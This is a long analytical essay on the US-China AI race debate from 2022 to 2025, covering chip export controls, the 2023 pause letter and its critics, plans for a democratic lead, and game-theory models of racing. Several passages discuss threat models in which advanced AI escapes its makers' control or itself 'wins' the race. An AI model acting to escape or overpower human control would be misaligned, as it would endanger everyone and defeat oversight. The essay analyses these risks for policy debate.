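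Citing *Wired*, Transformer names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan as central to the controls. Matheny had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2013 model of racing, and had sat on the Commission. Transformer also reports that the controls arose partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That belief probably mattered more later, since Transformer says key officials grew much more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the month after the controls were announced. The public case for the controls in 2022 was largely military, and included the worry that China would use the chips in supercomputers to model weapons.

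Most of the measures Schmidt and NSCAI had asked for would have extended America's lead by speeding up its own progress, whereas the new controls were meant to slow China down. NSCAI had also favoured controls on equipment, but it insisted in *Technology Protection* (2021) that they must not replace investment. Once the US government restricted chips for all of China, Chinese hospitals and universities lost access to them along with the army.

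Triolo thinks the controls did more harm than good. He estimates that they cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and he counts China's later restrictions on critical minerals as part of the harm. He argues that the military case for the controls was largely mistaken, because the most advanced Chinese AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. His most serious objections are that the controls obstruct any international safety regime, since none can work without China, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the chips come from, if it were convinced that America was close to AGI. He also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

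The argument about civilian companies is the weakest part. The plan that Triolo helped translate calls for civilian and military institutions to share AI advances, so a developer's current customers are a poor guide to where its technology may end up. The harm to safety cooperation is harder to dismiss, but it is also hard to measure because nobody knows what Beijing would have agreed to without the controls.

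Defenders reply that denial works where governments apply it firmly. CNAS (2025) called the EUV ban "remarkably successful" because it forced China into years of expensive attempts to build its own machines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* credits American and allied controls with keeping EUV machines out of China, but warns that Huawei could still make huge numbers of cutting-edge chips with older tools. Ball (2025) told Congress that the American rules on equipment were sound and that the weakness lay with allies whose companies kept selling to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that strict restrictions had some effect on the firms they named, though Chinese companies got around them by disguising who was buying. The Biden administration kept adding to the controls, and in December 2024 it put 140 more companies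 on its trade blacklist (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*).

But the defenders' best example is the EUV ban, which began in 2019 and covered only one kind of machine, so it is weaker evidence for the much wider rules of 2022.

The two sides also disagree about whether the controls pushed China into building its own chip industry. Triolo says that even Schmidt now more or less admits that the controls sped up Chinese progress. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that Beijing set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking tools in September 2015, seven years before the controls. One was for Chinese suppliers to provide 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025. The controls did not create the goal, but they could have made Chinese firms and officials pursue it harder. They also made it harder to test the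 claim that China would race whatever democracies did, because after October 2022 a new Chinese chip factory could be a sign of ambition, a response to losing American supplies, or both.

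## 2023: the call for a pause and the reply that China would not stop

On 22 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange such a pause quickly.

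During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and independent experts would audit how developers applied them. The signatories also wanted new AI regulators and tracking of large pools of computing power. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that people could keep using existing models and doing most AI research. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

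The signatories were worried about a race between laboratories, and the letter does not mention China or a treaty. Its phrase "all key actors" could have included Chinese companies. But a moratorium that governments could impose quickly sounded like one the United States would impose on itself, and critics in Washington usually took it that way.

### The reply from Washington

Eric Schmidt replied about two weeks later, telling an Australian newspaper that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). Even so, he thought people might be understating the danger of AI, and he feared a race to the bottom in which companies released products they did not understand. But he expected any government response to be clumsy, so he wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails.

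On 19 April Senator Mike Rounds raised the letter at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee. He thought it riskier to pause while rivals leapt ahead, and asked three witnesses whether other countries might pause too. Jason Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, said a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible". Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir asked what would be different after five months and 29 days, except that the adversary would have gained. Two weeks later John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023). Craig Martell, who ran the Pentagon's AI office, said America would lose its leadership if it stopped for six months.

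Matheny based his view on the difficulty of checking compliance, while the others mostly treated it as obvious that China would continue. He rejected a pause but wanted another restraint, government licensing of large models.

### Why a few months might matter

Prasad and Welch make a fuller case in *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. They distinguish a definite race, which has a finish line and a permanent winner, from an indefinite race, which has neither. They think AI is an indefinite race, like two hikers running from a bear, where whoever is behind at any moment is in danger. Their argument therefore holds even if AI has no finish line, an objection that Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also raised in the magazine Vox.

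One danger they describe is that if China developed economically transformative AI first, its economy could pull away from America's at an accelerating rate. They argue that large wars tend to go to the side with the larger economy. Germany and Japan had better forces early in the Second World War, but the Allies outproduced them. The other danger is that China might attack Taiwan. Leaders who think their position is about to worsen can feel what the historian Nicholas Mulder calls "temporal claustrophobia", a pressure to act now or never. If Xi Jinping saw China draw level with the United States but did not expect that to last, he might attack while he could.

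This is a stronger argument than Sherman's because it doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage, or even a permanent loss of the lead. Losing the lead for some months could be disastrous even if America later recovered it. But an American sprint might also make a war over Taiwan more likely. In Mulder's example, Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected to become ever more dependent on the Americans. Chinese leaders who watched an American lead grow, and who could no longer buy the best chips, might feel the same pressure. It is hard to say whether the sprint or the pause would be more dangerous.

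Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the moral case in a June 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He dismissed four common worries about AI, including that it would kill everyone, and accepted a fifth, that bad people would misuse it. But he wrote that the "single greatest risk" was that China would achieve global AI dominance and the West would not. He claimed that China's rulers see AI purely as a way to control their population and intend to spread that vision abroad through 5G networks, loans and consumer apps. He wanted America to develop AI as fast as possible and use it in every part of the economy. He compared this to President Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union and summed it up as "We win, they lose" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

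Andreessen also thought that stopping AI was impossible. In his view, anyone can learn to build it from free courses and published code, so a ban would need something like a world government that monitored every computer. This fits badly with his fear of Chinese dominance, because if AI spreads so easily that nobody can stop it, neither China nor America could easily keep it from the other for long. He might answer that dominance means having the rest of the world use your products, as his examples of networks and apps suggest, but under the letter's pause American companies could have kept selling every product they already had. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI companies, which is a reason to check his claims about China with some care, though not to reject them.

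In a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI, the AI researcher Nora Belrose gave a version of this reply that barely depends on China's character. Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Belrose expected that any real pause would leave some countries out. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers would move to laboratories in laxer countries. Governments outside the pause would court investment in the hope of leaping ahead. AI development would continue, but more of it would happen where people cared less about safety.

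Belrose added that as the other countries caught up, politicians would come under pressure to lift the pause quickly, much as the follower sets a deadline in Gan's model. Chips would have kept improving during the pause, so companies could suddenly train much larger models. People in the debate called this a compute overhang, and feared it because a sudden jump gives researchers little time to find and fix a model's faults.

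Belrose's argument holds only if some country outside the pause has enough chips. Supporters of a pause planned to deny chips to countries that refused to join, and the export controls of October 2022 suggest that Washington was willing to do that. Alexander thought this would slow such countries only a little, because their own chips would eventually be good enough. Denying them chips would probably make a good deal of difference during a pause of a few years, but Belrose's objection is hard to answer if the pause is permanent.

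She also thought most treaties of this kind fail, and that one strong enough to work would involve some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim, who favoured regulation and a limited pause, pointed to arms-control treaties and the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. He said these had done some good and none had led to tyranny. But another participant's comparison with nuclear weapons persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued.

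Nobody in the debate defended the letter's own proposal, although many of the participants had signed it. According to Alexander, most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway, so an immediate pause would change little. That is a good objection to the letter, but it also weakens the reply that China would not stop. If American companies were not about to train anything larger, promising not to would have done little to slow them down or help China.

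### Whether the fastest country wins

In *Fear not the Chinese bots*, published in Nonzero in April 2023, the journalist Robert Wright replied to what he called the "Because China" argument. He quoted a Microsoft executive who did not believe for a moment that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had. Wright pointed out that China was already being cautious in some ways. It had just published draft rules for AI that the columnist Ezra Klein thought were much stricter than anything the United States or Europe was considering.

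In the Senate, Sankar had used China's insistence on socialist content in AI models to make the opposite point, that Chinese AI would be dangerous if it became the world's standard. Both points can be true, because strict rules can slow companies down and also make their products worse for free speech. But Wright conceded that the rules might be meant to keep research under central control, and that the government might be speeding up work in its own laboratories. Rules about what a chatbot may tell the public are weak evidence about those laboratories.

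Wright argued that America was more likely to lose by harming itself than by showing restraint. He thought a Chinese invasion extremely improbable, and he doubted that China would try to cripple the American economy, since many Chinese livelihoods depend on it. But he found it quite plausible that America would harm itself. Partisan groups could flood social media with convincing bots, and AI could put many people out of work in a bitterly divided country, while China watched from a few paces back and stayed stable. On this view, rivalry with China is itself a reason for America to be careful.

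Andreessen answers that the harms are mostly imaginary and that faster growth would create more jobs than it destroyed. Prasad and Welch could add that growth, even if disruptive, decides who is stronger in the long run. Wright had no evidence that the disruption would outweigh the gains from growth. His examples, bots and job losses, also support rules about the use of AI better than they support the letter's call for a pause. Both come from using AI, and tools already coming onto the market could cause them, so a pause in training larger models would not have prevented them.

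Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, thought the danger lay in the systems themselves. In Time, on 31 May 2023, she cited her survey of more than 550 AI researchers, almost half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that very advanced AI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing would harm even a selfish country's interests. Most people who make the race argument assume, without saying so, that going fast is in the racer's own interest, and Grace disputed that assumption.

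She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint and that she could sprint more carefully than he would.

To take an invented example, suppose Bob will certainly sprint and has a 20% chance of breaking the ice. A second sprinter would beat him across but add a separate 10% chance of breaking it.

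- If she walks, the ice holds with probability 0.8, and Bob reaches the riches first.
- If she sprints, it holds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and she reaches them first.

If Bob sprints whatever she does, she has a 72% chance of getting across by sprinting and an 80% chance by walking, so she should sprint if his victory is worth less to her than nine-tenths of her own. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory would therefore sprint. But if Bob would walk as long as she did, the ice would hold and both would get across, so sprinting would put her first at a 28% risk of drowning everyone. Grace's analogy is most persuasive if the rival's pace depends on one's own, which the race argument denies. If the rival would sprint anyway, the analogy supports restraint only if a second sprinter adds a lot of danger or second place is tolerable.

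Grace claimed only that AI is "not clearly" an arms race. Grace (2026) returned to the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* because people kept answering that the companies were visibly racing. She agreed that they are, but argued that people can race even when it is against their interest. She imagined cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is not a good enough reason to join them. She also thought the mistake is politically harmful, because people who assume that rivals are bound to race stop trying to persuade them not to.

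Prasad and Welch accept part of this. They want America to increase its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming". They disagree with Grace mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, and the behaviour of Chinese laboratories has little bearing on that.

### When a short lead matters

Before the letter, Alexander had raised the objection that slowing AI would mostly slow the United States and let others win, as Grace recounted in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. But Alexander argued against a version of it in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, writing that nobody really won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors grew rich, he wrote, but the balance of power hardly changed, and all developed countries now have all three technologies.

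Alexander thought that a country two years behind in AI would usually just have somewhat worse AI. Most weapons are like this. When America built the stealth bomber, its enemies still had planes, just slightly worse ones. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, and there was no weaker version that could destroy half a city.

He allowed one exception, a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more capable within days or even overnight by improving itself. A rival six months ahead could then suddenly have fusion power and starships. But nobody would have time to test each version before the next one appeared, so Alexander thought the AI would almost certainly not do what its makers wanted. He therefore saw alignment as more important than the lead in a fast takeoff, and losing a short lead as tolerable if AI is an ordinary technology. He complained that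 people were inconsistent when they dismissed the danger because AI is just another technology but refused to slow down because the race is so important.

The dilemma is a good reply to Andreessen, who dismisses the danger and also treats victory as vital. It works less well against people who expect something in between. Amodei thinks a slight lead might compound. If it did so over months or years, it could be decisive and still leave developers some time to correct mistakes. Alexander also admitted that an AI lead might tip the outcome of a badly timed war, which is close to what Prasad and Welch fear.

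Alexander also argued that it would hardly matter who controlled AI after a fast takeoff, since there would be plenty for everyone, and a ruler nobody could overthrow would have no reason to put people in camps. If so, an authoritarian lead would not be much worse than a democratic one. This is the weakest part of his essay, because the argument assumes that rulers oppress people only out of fear. He conceded that it would fail if the ruler were a sadist.

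Transformer reports that after ChatGPT, ideas such as "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular among policymakers in Washington. These ideas describe the one scenario in which Alexander agreed that a short lead could be decisive. He had concluded that alignment should be the main worry in that scenario, but the policymakers' strategy was to stop China from getting there first.

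### Whether a lead leaves room to slow down

Another answer is to accept nearly all of the race argument but deny that a modest delay would lose America its lead. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) gave evidence for this view in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* that June. Chinese researchers told them that China's large language models were at least two or three years behind America's. A celebrated Beijing model, WuDao 2.0, had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but its makers had combined several models, which inflated the count. When the Chinese company Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, it showed only recorded examples. Of the Chinese models they studied, they found 17 that used chips from the American company Nvidia and three that used Chinese chips.

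They thought Sam Altman's fear about regulation was overblown. He had warned the Senate in May that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". They drew no conclusion about a pause, but their figures bear on it. If China was two years behind, Martell was wrong that America would lose its leadership by stopping for six months. They also compared Chinese developers to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream. Such a cyclist would probably slow down if the leaders did, as the follower does in Gan's model.

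Some people in the 2023 debate wanted developers to use their lead to pause. In what Alexander calls a surgical pause, the leading developers would keep working until they were about to build dangerous AI, then stop for slightly less time than their rivals needed to catch up. Researchers would get the extra months when they had the most advanced models to study. A single laboratory could do this without waiting for others, but it would need to know how long its lead was and when the danger was near, and it might be wrong about both. Politicians and company leaders later based plans for a democratic victory in the AI race on a similar idea.

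Theft is another difficulty. Matheny told the senators that if a rival used AI to develop cyber or biological weapons, it would most likely have stolen the model from the United States or built it with American technology. A rival could erase a lead of any length by stealing a model, so a laboratory that races ahead without good security may also be helping its rival advance. Matheny thought the strongest argument for a pause was that laboratories could use the time to improve their security.

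Alexander estimated America's lead again in late 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put it at about ten times as much compute as China, or one to two years. He estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, which would cut the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8. He argued that chip exports mattered far more. He cited projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if chip smuggling stopped and 10 times as much if it continued. If Washington let companies sell advanced chips to China, the ratio could fall to about two.

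These figures are strong evidence against the claim that safety rules would lose the race, at least for rules as light as those. They are much less relevant to a pause, because a country that stops training makes no progress until it resumes. A six-month pause fits comfortably within a lead of two or three years, but it would be much riskier with the shorter lead that Anthropic described in 2026.

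### Which pause people are arguing about

Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary dialogue about how little this argument had changed. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause with China that both countries could verify. The opponent replies that if America paused unilaterally, China would destroy it. The supporter explains the proposal again and suggests two better objections, that China might refuse to sign or might sign and then cheat. The opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause until somebody cuts the microphone.

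As evidence that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause", Alexander cites the best-known advocates of a pause. The campaign group PauseAI writes that it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the most famous advocate of a halt, wants major powers to declare that they are willing to stop, with enough of them doing so that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, who spoke at protests for a pause, wants the companies to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then everyone else. The reply that China would not stop does not by itself answer any of these plans.

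The dialogue is unfair to the better opponents. Rounds asked in 2023 whether other countries might pause too, and Matheny answered that nobody could verify it. Belrose argued against international enforcement as well as against stopping alone. Supporters are also partly to blame for the confusion, since the 2023 letter called for a quick moratorium without explaining how China would come to join it. And some people do favour limited unilateral restraint, such as the surgical pause Alexander described in 2023 and some of the 2026 proposals to slow down.

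The dispute over a treaty depends on inspections and on what Beijing wants. Alexander's supporter thinks that monitoring data centres could be less intrusive than monitoring nuclear weapons, and that China has a stronger incentive to pause than America because China is losing. The second claim is doubtful, because a pause that froze both countries' positions would keep China in second place, and a country that is behind may prefer to race, as the model by Roussel and colleagues allows.

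## 2024 and early 2025: plans for democracies to win first

Most people who rejected the 2023 pause explained why the United States should keep developing AI, but said much less about what it should do with its lead or how the contest would end. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, the head of Anthropic and a congressional commission each proposed a way for democracies to win. Critics soon asked whether these plans could work even if the assumptions behind them were right.

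### A lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI far more capable than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. His plan for the rivalry with China is in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*:

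1. American laboratories tighten their security, because China could otherwise steal their key algorithms or even a finished model.
2. The United States and its allies build a healthy lead, of perhaps two years.
3. When AI begins to speed up AI research, they "cash in" part of the lead to make it safe. They might delay for six months, or move much of their compute to alignment.
4. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it offers China a deal. China accepts safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return it gets a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody will interfere in its affairs.

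Aschenbrenner expected the winner to have overwhelming military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, he wrote, a coalition whose technology was 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. The leader might destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could fire them, by locating its submarines or sending in swarms of tiny drones. But Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence.

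The third step is a national version of the surgical pause from the 2023 debate, and it needs a long lead. Aschenbrenner thought that with a lead of only two months, America would almost certainly race through the most dangerous period without slowing down. He did not assume America would have a long lead. Aschenbrenner (2024) complained that the laboratories were handing their secrets to China "on a silver platter". He also thought China could make good enough chips at two or three times the cost, and could build power stations for them much faster than America could.

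Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. If both had gone down to zero, a secret crash programme could have put one of them far ahead. Aschenbrenner thought an AI treaty would resemble the second case, since a lead of a few months might be decisive. Even if the American and Chinese governments were both honest, they could fail to keep such a treaty if each feared that the other would break it first.

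His account of China fits the race argument less well. He expected Beijing to "wake up" to AGI when it saw dramatic advances, soaring AI revenue and trillion-dollar data centres, most of which he expected to be American, and he did not say that it was already racing. In the meantime, he wanted the United States to assume that it would face an all-out Chinese effort. That assumption makes sense for a laboratory deciding how well to guard its secrets. But if American progress prompts Beijing to race, China's pace depends partly on America's.

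The deal in the fourth step has a problem too, because by the time China had kept its side, the United States would be strong enough to interfere in Chinese affairs whenever it liked, and China could not stop it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help countries make binding commitments, but only as a possibility.

### Amodei's entente

Four months later, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* described what AI might do for health, poverty and work if all went well. Its section on peace proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build bigger models quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in AI's benefits (the "carrot") to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy.

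As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated. Amodei hoped that eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain as everyone else. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. The word "entente" and the rough strategy came from a paper that RAND was about to publish.

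Amodei acknowledged that AI does not naturally favour democracy. He thought it might well help autocrats more, through surveillance and propaganda, so he wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. At best, their temporary advantage would become a lasting one, leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

The two men would offer Beijing rather different things. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Amodei hoped democracies would use their AI to open channels of information that autocracies could not block, and that dissidents everywhere would have an AI adviser skilled at undermining repressive governments. Someone worried about people living under autocracy may well prefer Amodei's version. The Chinese Communist Party would not, since it could lose power by accepting the offer. The entente would therefore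 probably have to rely on pressure more than Amodei suggested, at least with China.

In his proposal, Amodei also said less about safety than Aschenbrenner did. He called on democracies to scale up quickly but did not say how much of their lead they should give up to make AI safe. He did not make safety a central use of the lead until 2026.

In December 2024, the Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny helped write, also urged Washington to start working very hard with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI.

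### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a standing body that studies for Congress how economic ties with China affect American security. Its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) went to congressional leaders on 19 November, two weeks after the presidential election, with 32 recommendations. The first, according to the government technology site MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

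The US government commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is closer to superintelligence than to what most people mean by AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI companies and a "DX" rating from the Pentagon, which gives a project priority for supplies. It stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategies, according to a news report reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*.

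The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commissioners' statement that the United States and China were "neck and neck". But they were writing about critical technologies in general, with each country leading in some, so the phrase is poor evidence of a close race to AGI. Their proposal covered money, contracts and priority, but included nothing like Aschenbrenner's third and fourth steps, in which the winner slows down to make AI safe and then makes peace.

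Congress did not have to accept the recommendation, and in December 2024 *The Manhattan Trap* judged that the idea of racing to superintelligence had not yet much influenced American military or industrial policy. Most policymakers in Washington instead wanted a general technological advantage over China. Still, the recommendation may have mattered in Beijing, because a Chinese official who wanted to warn of an American AGI Manhattan Project could now quote a document sent to Congress. Sam Altman had reportedly told American officials about a Chinese project of this kind in 2017, but an official then could not find it.

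### What the plans take for granted

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the thinking behind plans like Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's the "dominance doctrine". Supporters assume that the leader in AI can use its lead to get further ahead, can design weapons nobody else can match, and can keep control of its AI. They generally present such plans as the best available chance of a good outcome and don't promise that democracies will win.

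The idea that a lead keeps growing also appeals to investors. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck obtained by the news site TechCrunch. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. A company that believes this would have a commercial reason to race even if there were no authoritarian states.

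People who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction agree with much of the dominance doctrine, including its predictions of sudden progress and enormous power. They disagree with it about whether anyone will be able to control the superintelligence.

### Tegmark's suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark, who led the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, made that objection to Amodei the same October, in *The Hopium Wars*. He called the race to AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. Both sides would lose if either finished, because companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also argued that pursuing the entente would virtually guarantee that China pursued its own version, and that both would cut corners.

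Tegmark agreed with Amodei about how powerful AI could become but disagreed about whether people would stay in charge of it. A reader's comment under the essay suggested that the dispute really depended on whether losing control was a bigger danger than lasting authoritarian rule. The reader put Amodei's chance of catastrophe at 5% to 25% and guessed that he gave lasting authoritarianism 50% to 75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Somebody who held both estimates could take the risk of catastrophe quite seriously and still want to race.

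As an alternative, Tegmark proposed developing "tool AI" at full speed, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. He thought it could deliver almost everything people want from AI, including new medicines and safer roads. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft. A company that wanted to build AGI would first have to show, with numbers, that it could control the system. For comparison, he put the permitted failure rate of a jet engine below 0.0001% per hour.

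Tegmark wanted the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty. They could later harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. This avoids the problem of trust only if both governments share his view of the danger. A government that was sure AGI would destroy whoever built it would hold back regardless of what its rival did. One that put the risk at 10% might take the chance if it thought its rival's standards were too loose or that its rival was cheating.

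### Why winning may not help

In *The Manhattan Trap*, finished a month after the commission reported, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman try to avoid the argument over how likely catastrophe is. They assume, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They then ask what else would be true if both assumptions held.

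The case for racing depends, among other things, on a single AI development changing the balance of power almost at once, as the atomic bomb did, and on nuclear weapons being unable to deter it. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up with their own projects, or see the danger early and interfere.

A well-informed rival would then regard an American project as a threat to its survival. Before the project was finished, it might attack data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's talk of an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry. The rival could instead steal the technology, which would eliminate the American lead. Better security would make theft harder but could make an attack more likely.

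Sudden progress also makes it harder to keep control of the AI, as Scott Alexander argued about a fast takeoff. Because the AI could defeat any army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as its enemies.

Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over China. They could stage a coup, and the public would have little chance to prevent it if the project were run quickly and in secret. Katzke and Futerman think the best remaining hope might be an enlightened despotism, which is not what supporters of a democratic victory want.

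This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions. It is weaker against people who expect AI to give a large advantage gradually, as Prasad and Welch did in their comparison with hikers running from a bear. Even the danger of a coup does not quite defeat the moral argument for an American victory, because a supporter can reply that America would at least have some chance of staying a democracy, whereas China would start as an autocracy.

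Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. That is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the threshold is low because 10 is much larger than 2, so anyone who thinks a lone racer would gain a great deal would reject the example.

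Katzke and Futerman also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI, because it would need the largest data centres. This seems optimistic, since companies build the largest data centres for commercial models, and the same training run might serve both purposes. They admit that verification would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

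### A two-state game

A simple game helps show where these writers disagree. The numbers are only illustrative. Each of two states can restrain itself or race to superintelligence. Racing ends in catastrophe with probability p, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both states.

- If both restrain themselves, each gets 60.
- If one races alone, it gets 100(1 − p) on average and the other gets 0.
- If both race, each gets 50(1 − p) on average, because each has an equal chance of winning.

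Let p be the probability of catastrophe. Against a rival that races, a state gets 50(1 − p) by racing and 0 by holding back, so it does better by racing unless catastrophe is certain. Against a rival that holds back, it gets 100(1 − p) by racing and 60 by holding back, so racing is better only if p is below 0.4. In that case each state does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If p is above 0.4, neither state gains by breaking mutual restraint, but each may still doubt that the other will hold back.

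| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Racing alone | Both racing | Trust needed for restraint to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 45 | Never pays |
| 0.3 | 70 | 35 | Never pays |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | Above 71% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | Above 50% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 10 | Above 20% |

The last column shows how likely a state must think its rival is to hold back. For any p above 0.4, this probability is 5(1 − p)/(1 + 5p).

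The 40% threshold is higher than the chance of catastrophe that some people in this debate assume. At the 5% to 25% that Tegmark's reader attributed to Amodei, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. But Katzke and Futerman count war and the loss of democracy as catastrophes, along with losing control of the AI. Three independent dangers of 10% each add up to a 27% chance that at least one happens, while three of 20% each add up to 49%. So two people who differ only modestly about each danger could be on opposite sides of the threshold.

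The threshold also depends on the value of mutual restraint. If it were 80 instead of 60, racing alone would no longer be the better choice once p reached 0.2. Tegmark's claim that tool AI can supply most of the benefits is a reason to value restraint more highly, even for governments that think his fears are exaggerated. Amodei's carrot would instead raise the payoff of 0 for the state that holds back. If the coalition shared enough of its gains to bring it above 50(1 − p), a rival would rather step aside than race.

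The game leaves out a point in Aschenbrenner's favour, which is that a state with a two-year lead could be more careful than two states racing side by side. The game gives both cases the same risk. Suppose instead that the risk is 0.2 for a lone racer and 0.6 when both race. Racing alone is then worth 80, which is more than restraint, but if both race, each gets 20. Making a long lead safer therefore gives both states more reason to seek one, though only one of them can have it.

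Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, on whether the winner could turn its technological lead into a decisive advantage. A more decisive advantage would raise the 100 in the illustrative game. If racing alone were worth 200(1 − p), the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and far more situations would be prisoner's dilemmas. Katzke and Futerman would answer that p rises too, because an advantage that large requires sudden progress and frightens rivals. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends partly on whether the prize or the danger grows faster, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

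### When a rival sees defeat coming

In the game, a state that falls behind accepts a payoff of 0. Aschenbrenner doubted that a real state would. He thought the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", because rivals would have a limited time to disable the leader's computers before the leader pulled away for good. He meant his deal partly to prevent a desperate Chinese attempt at sabotage.

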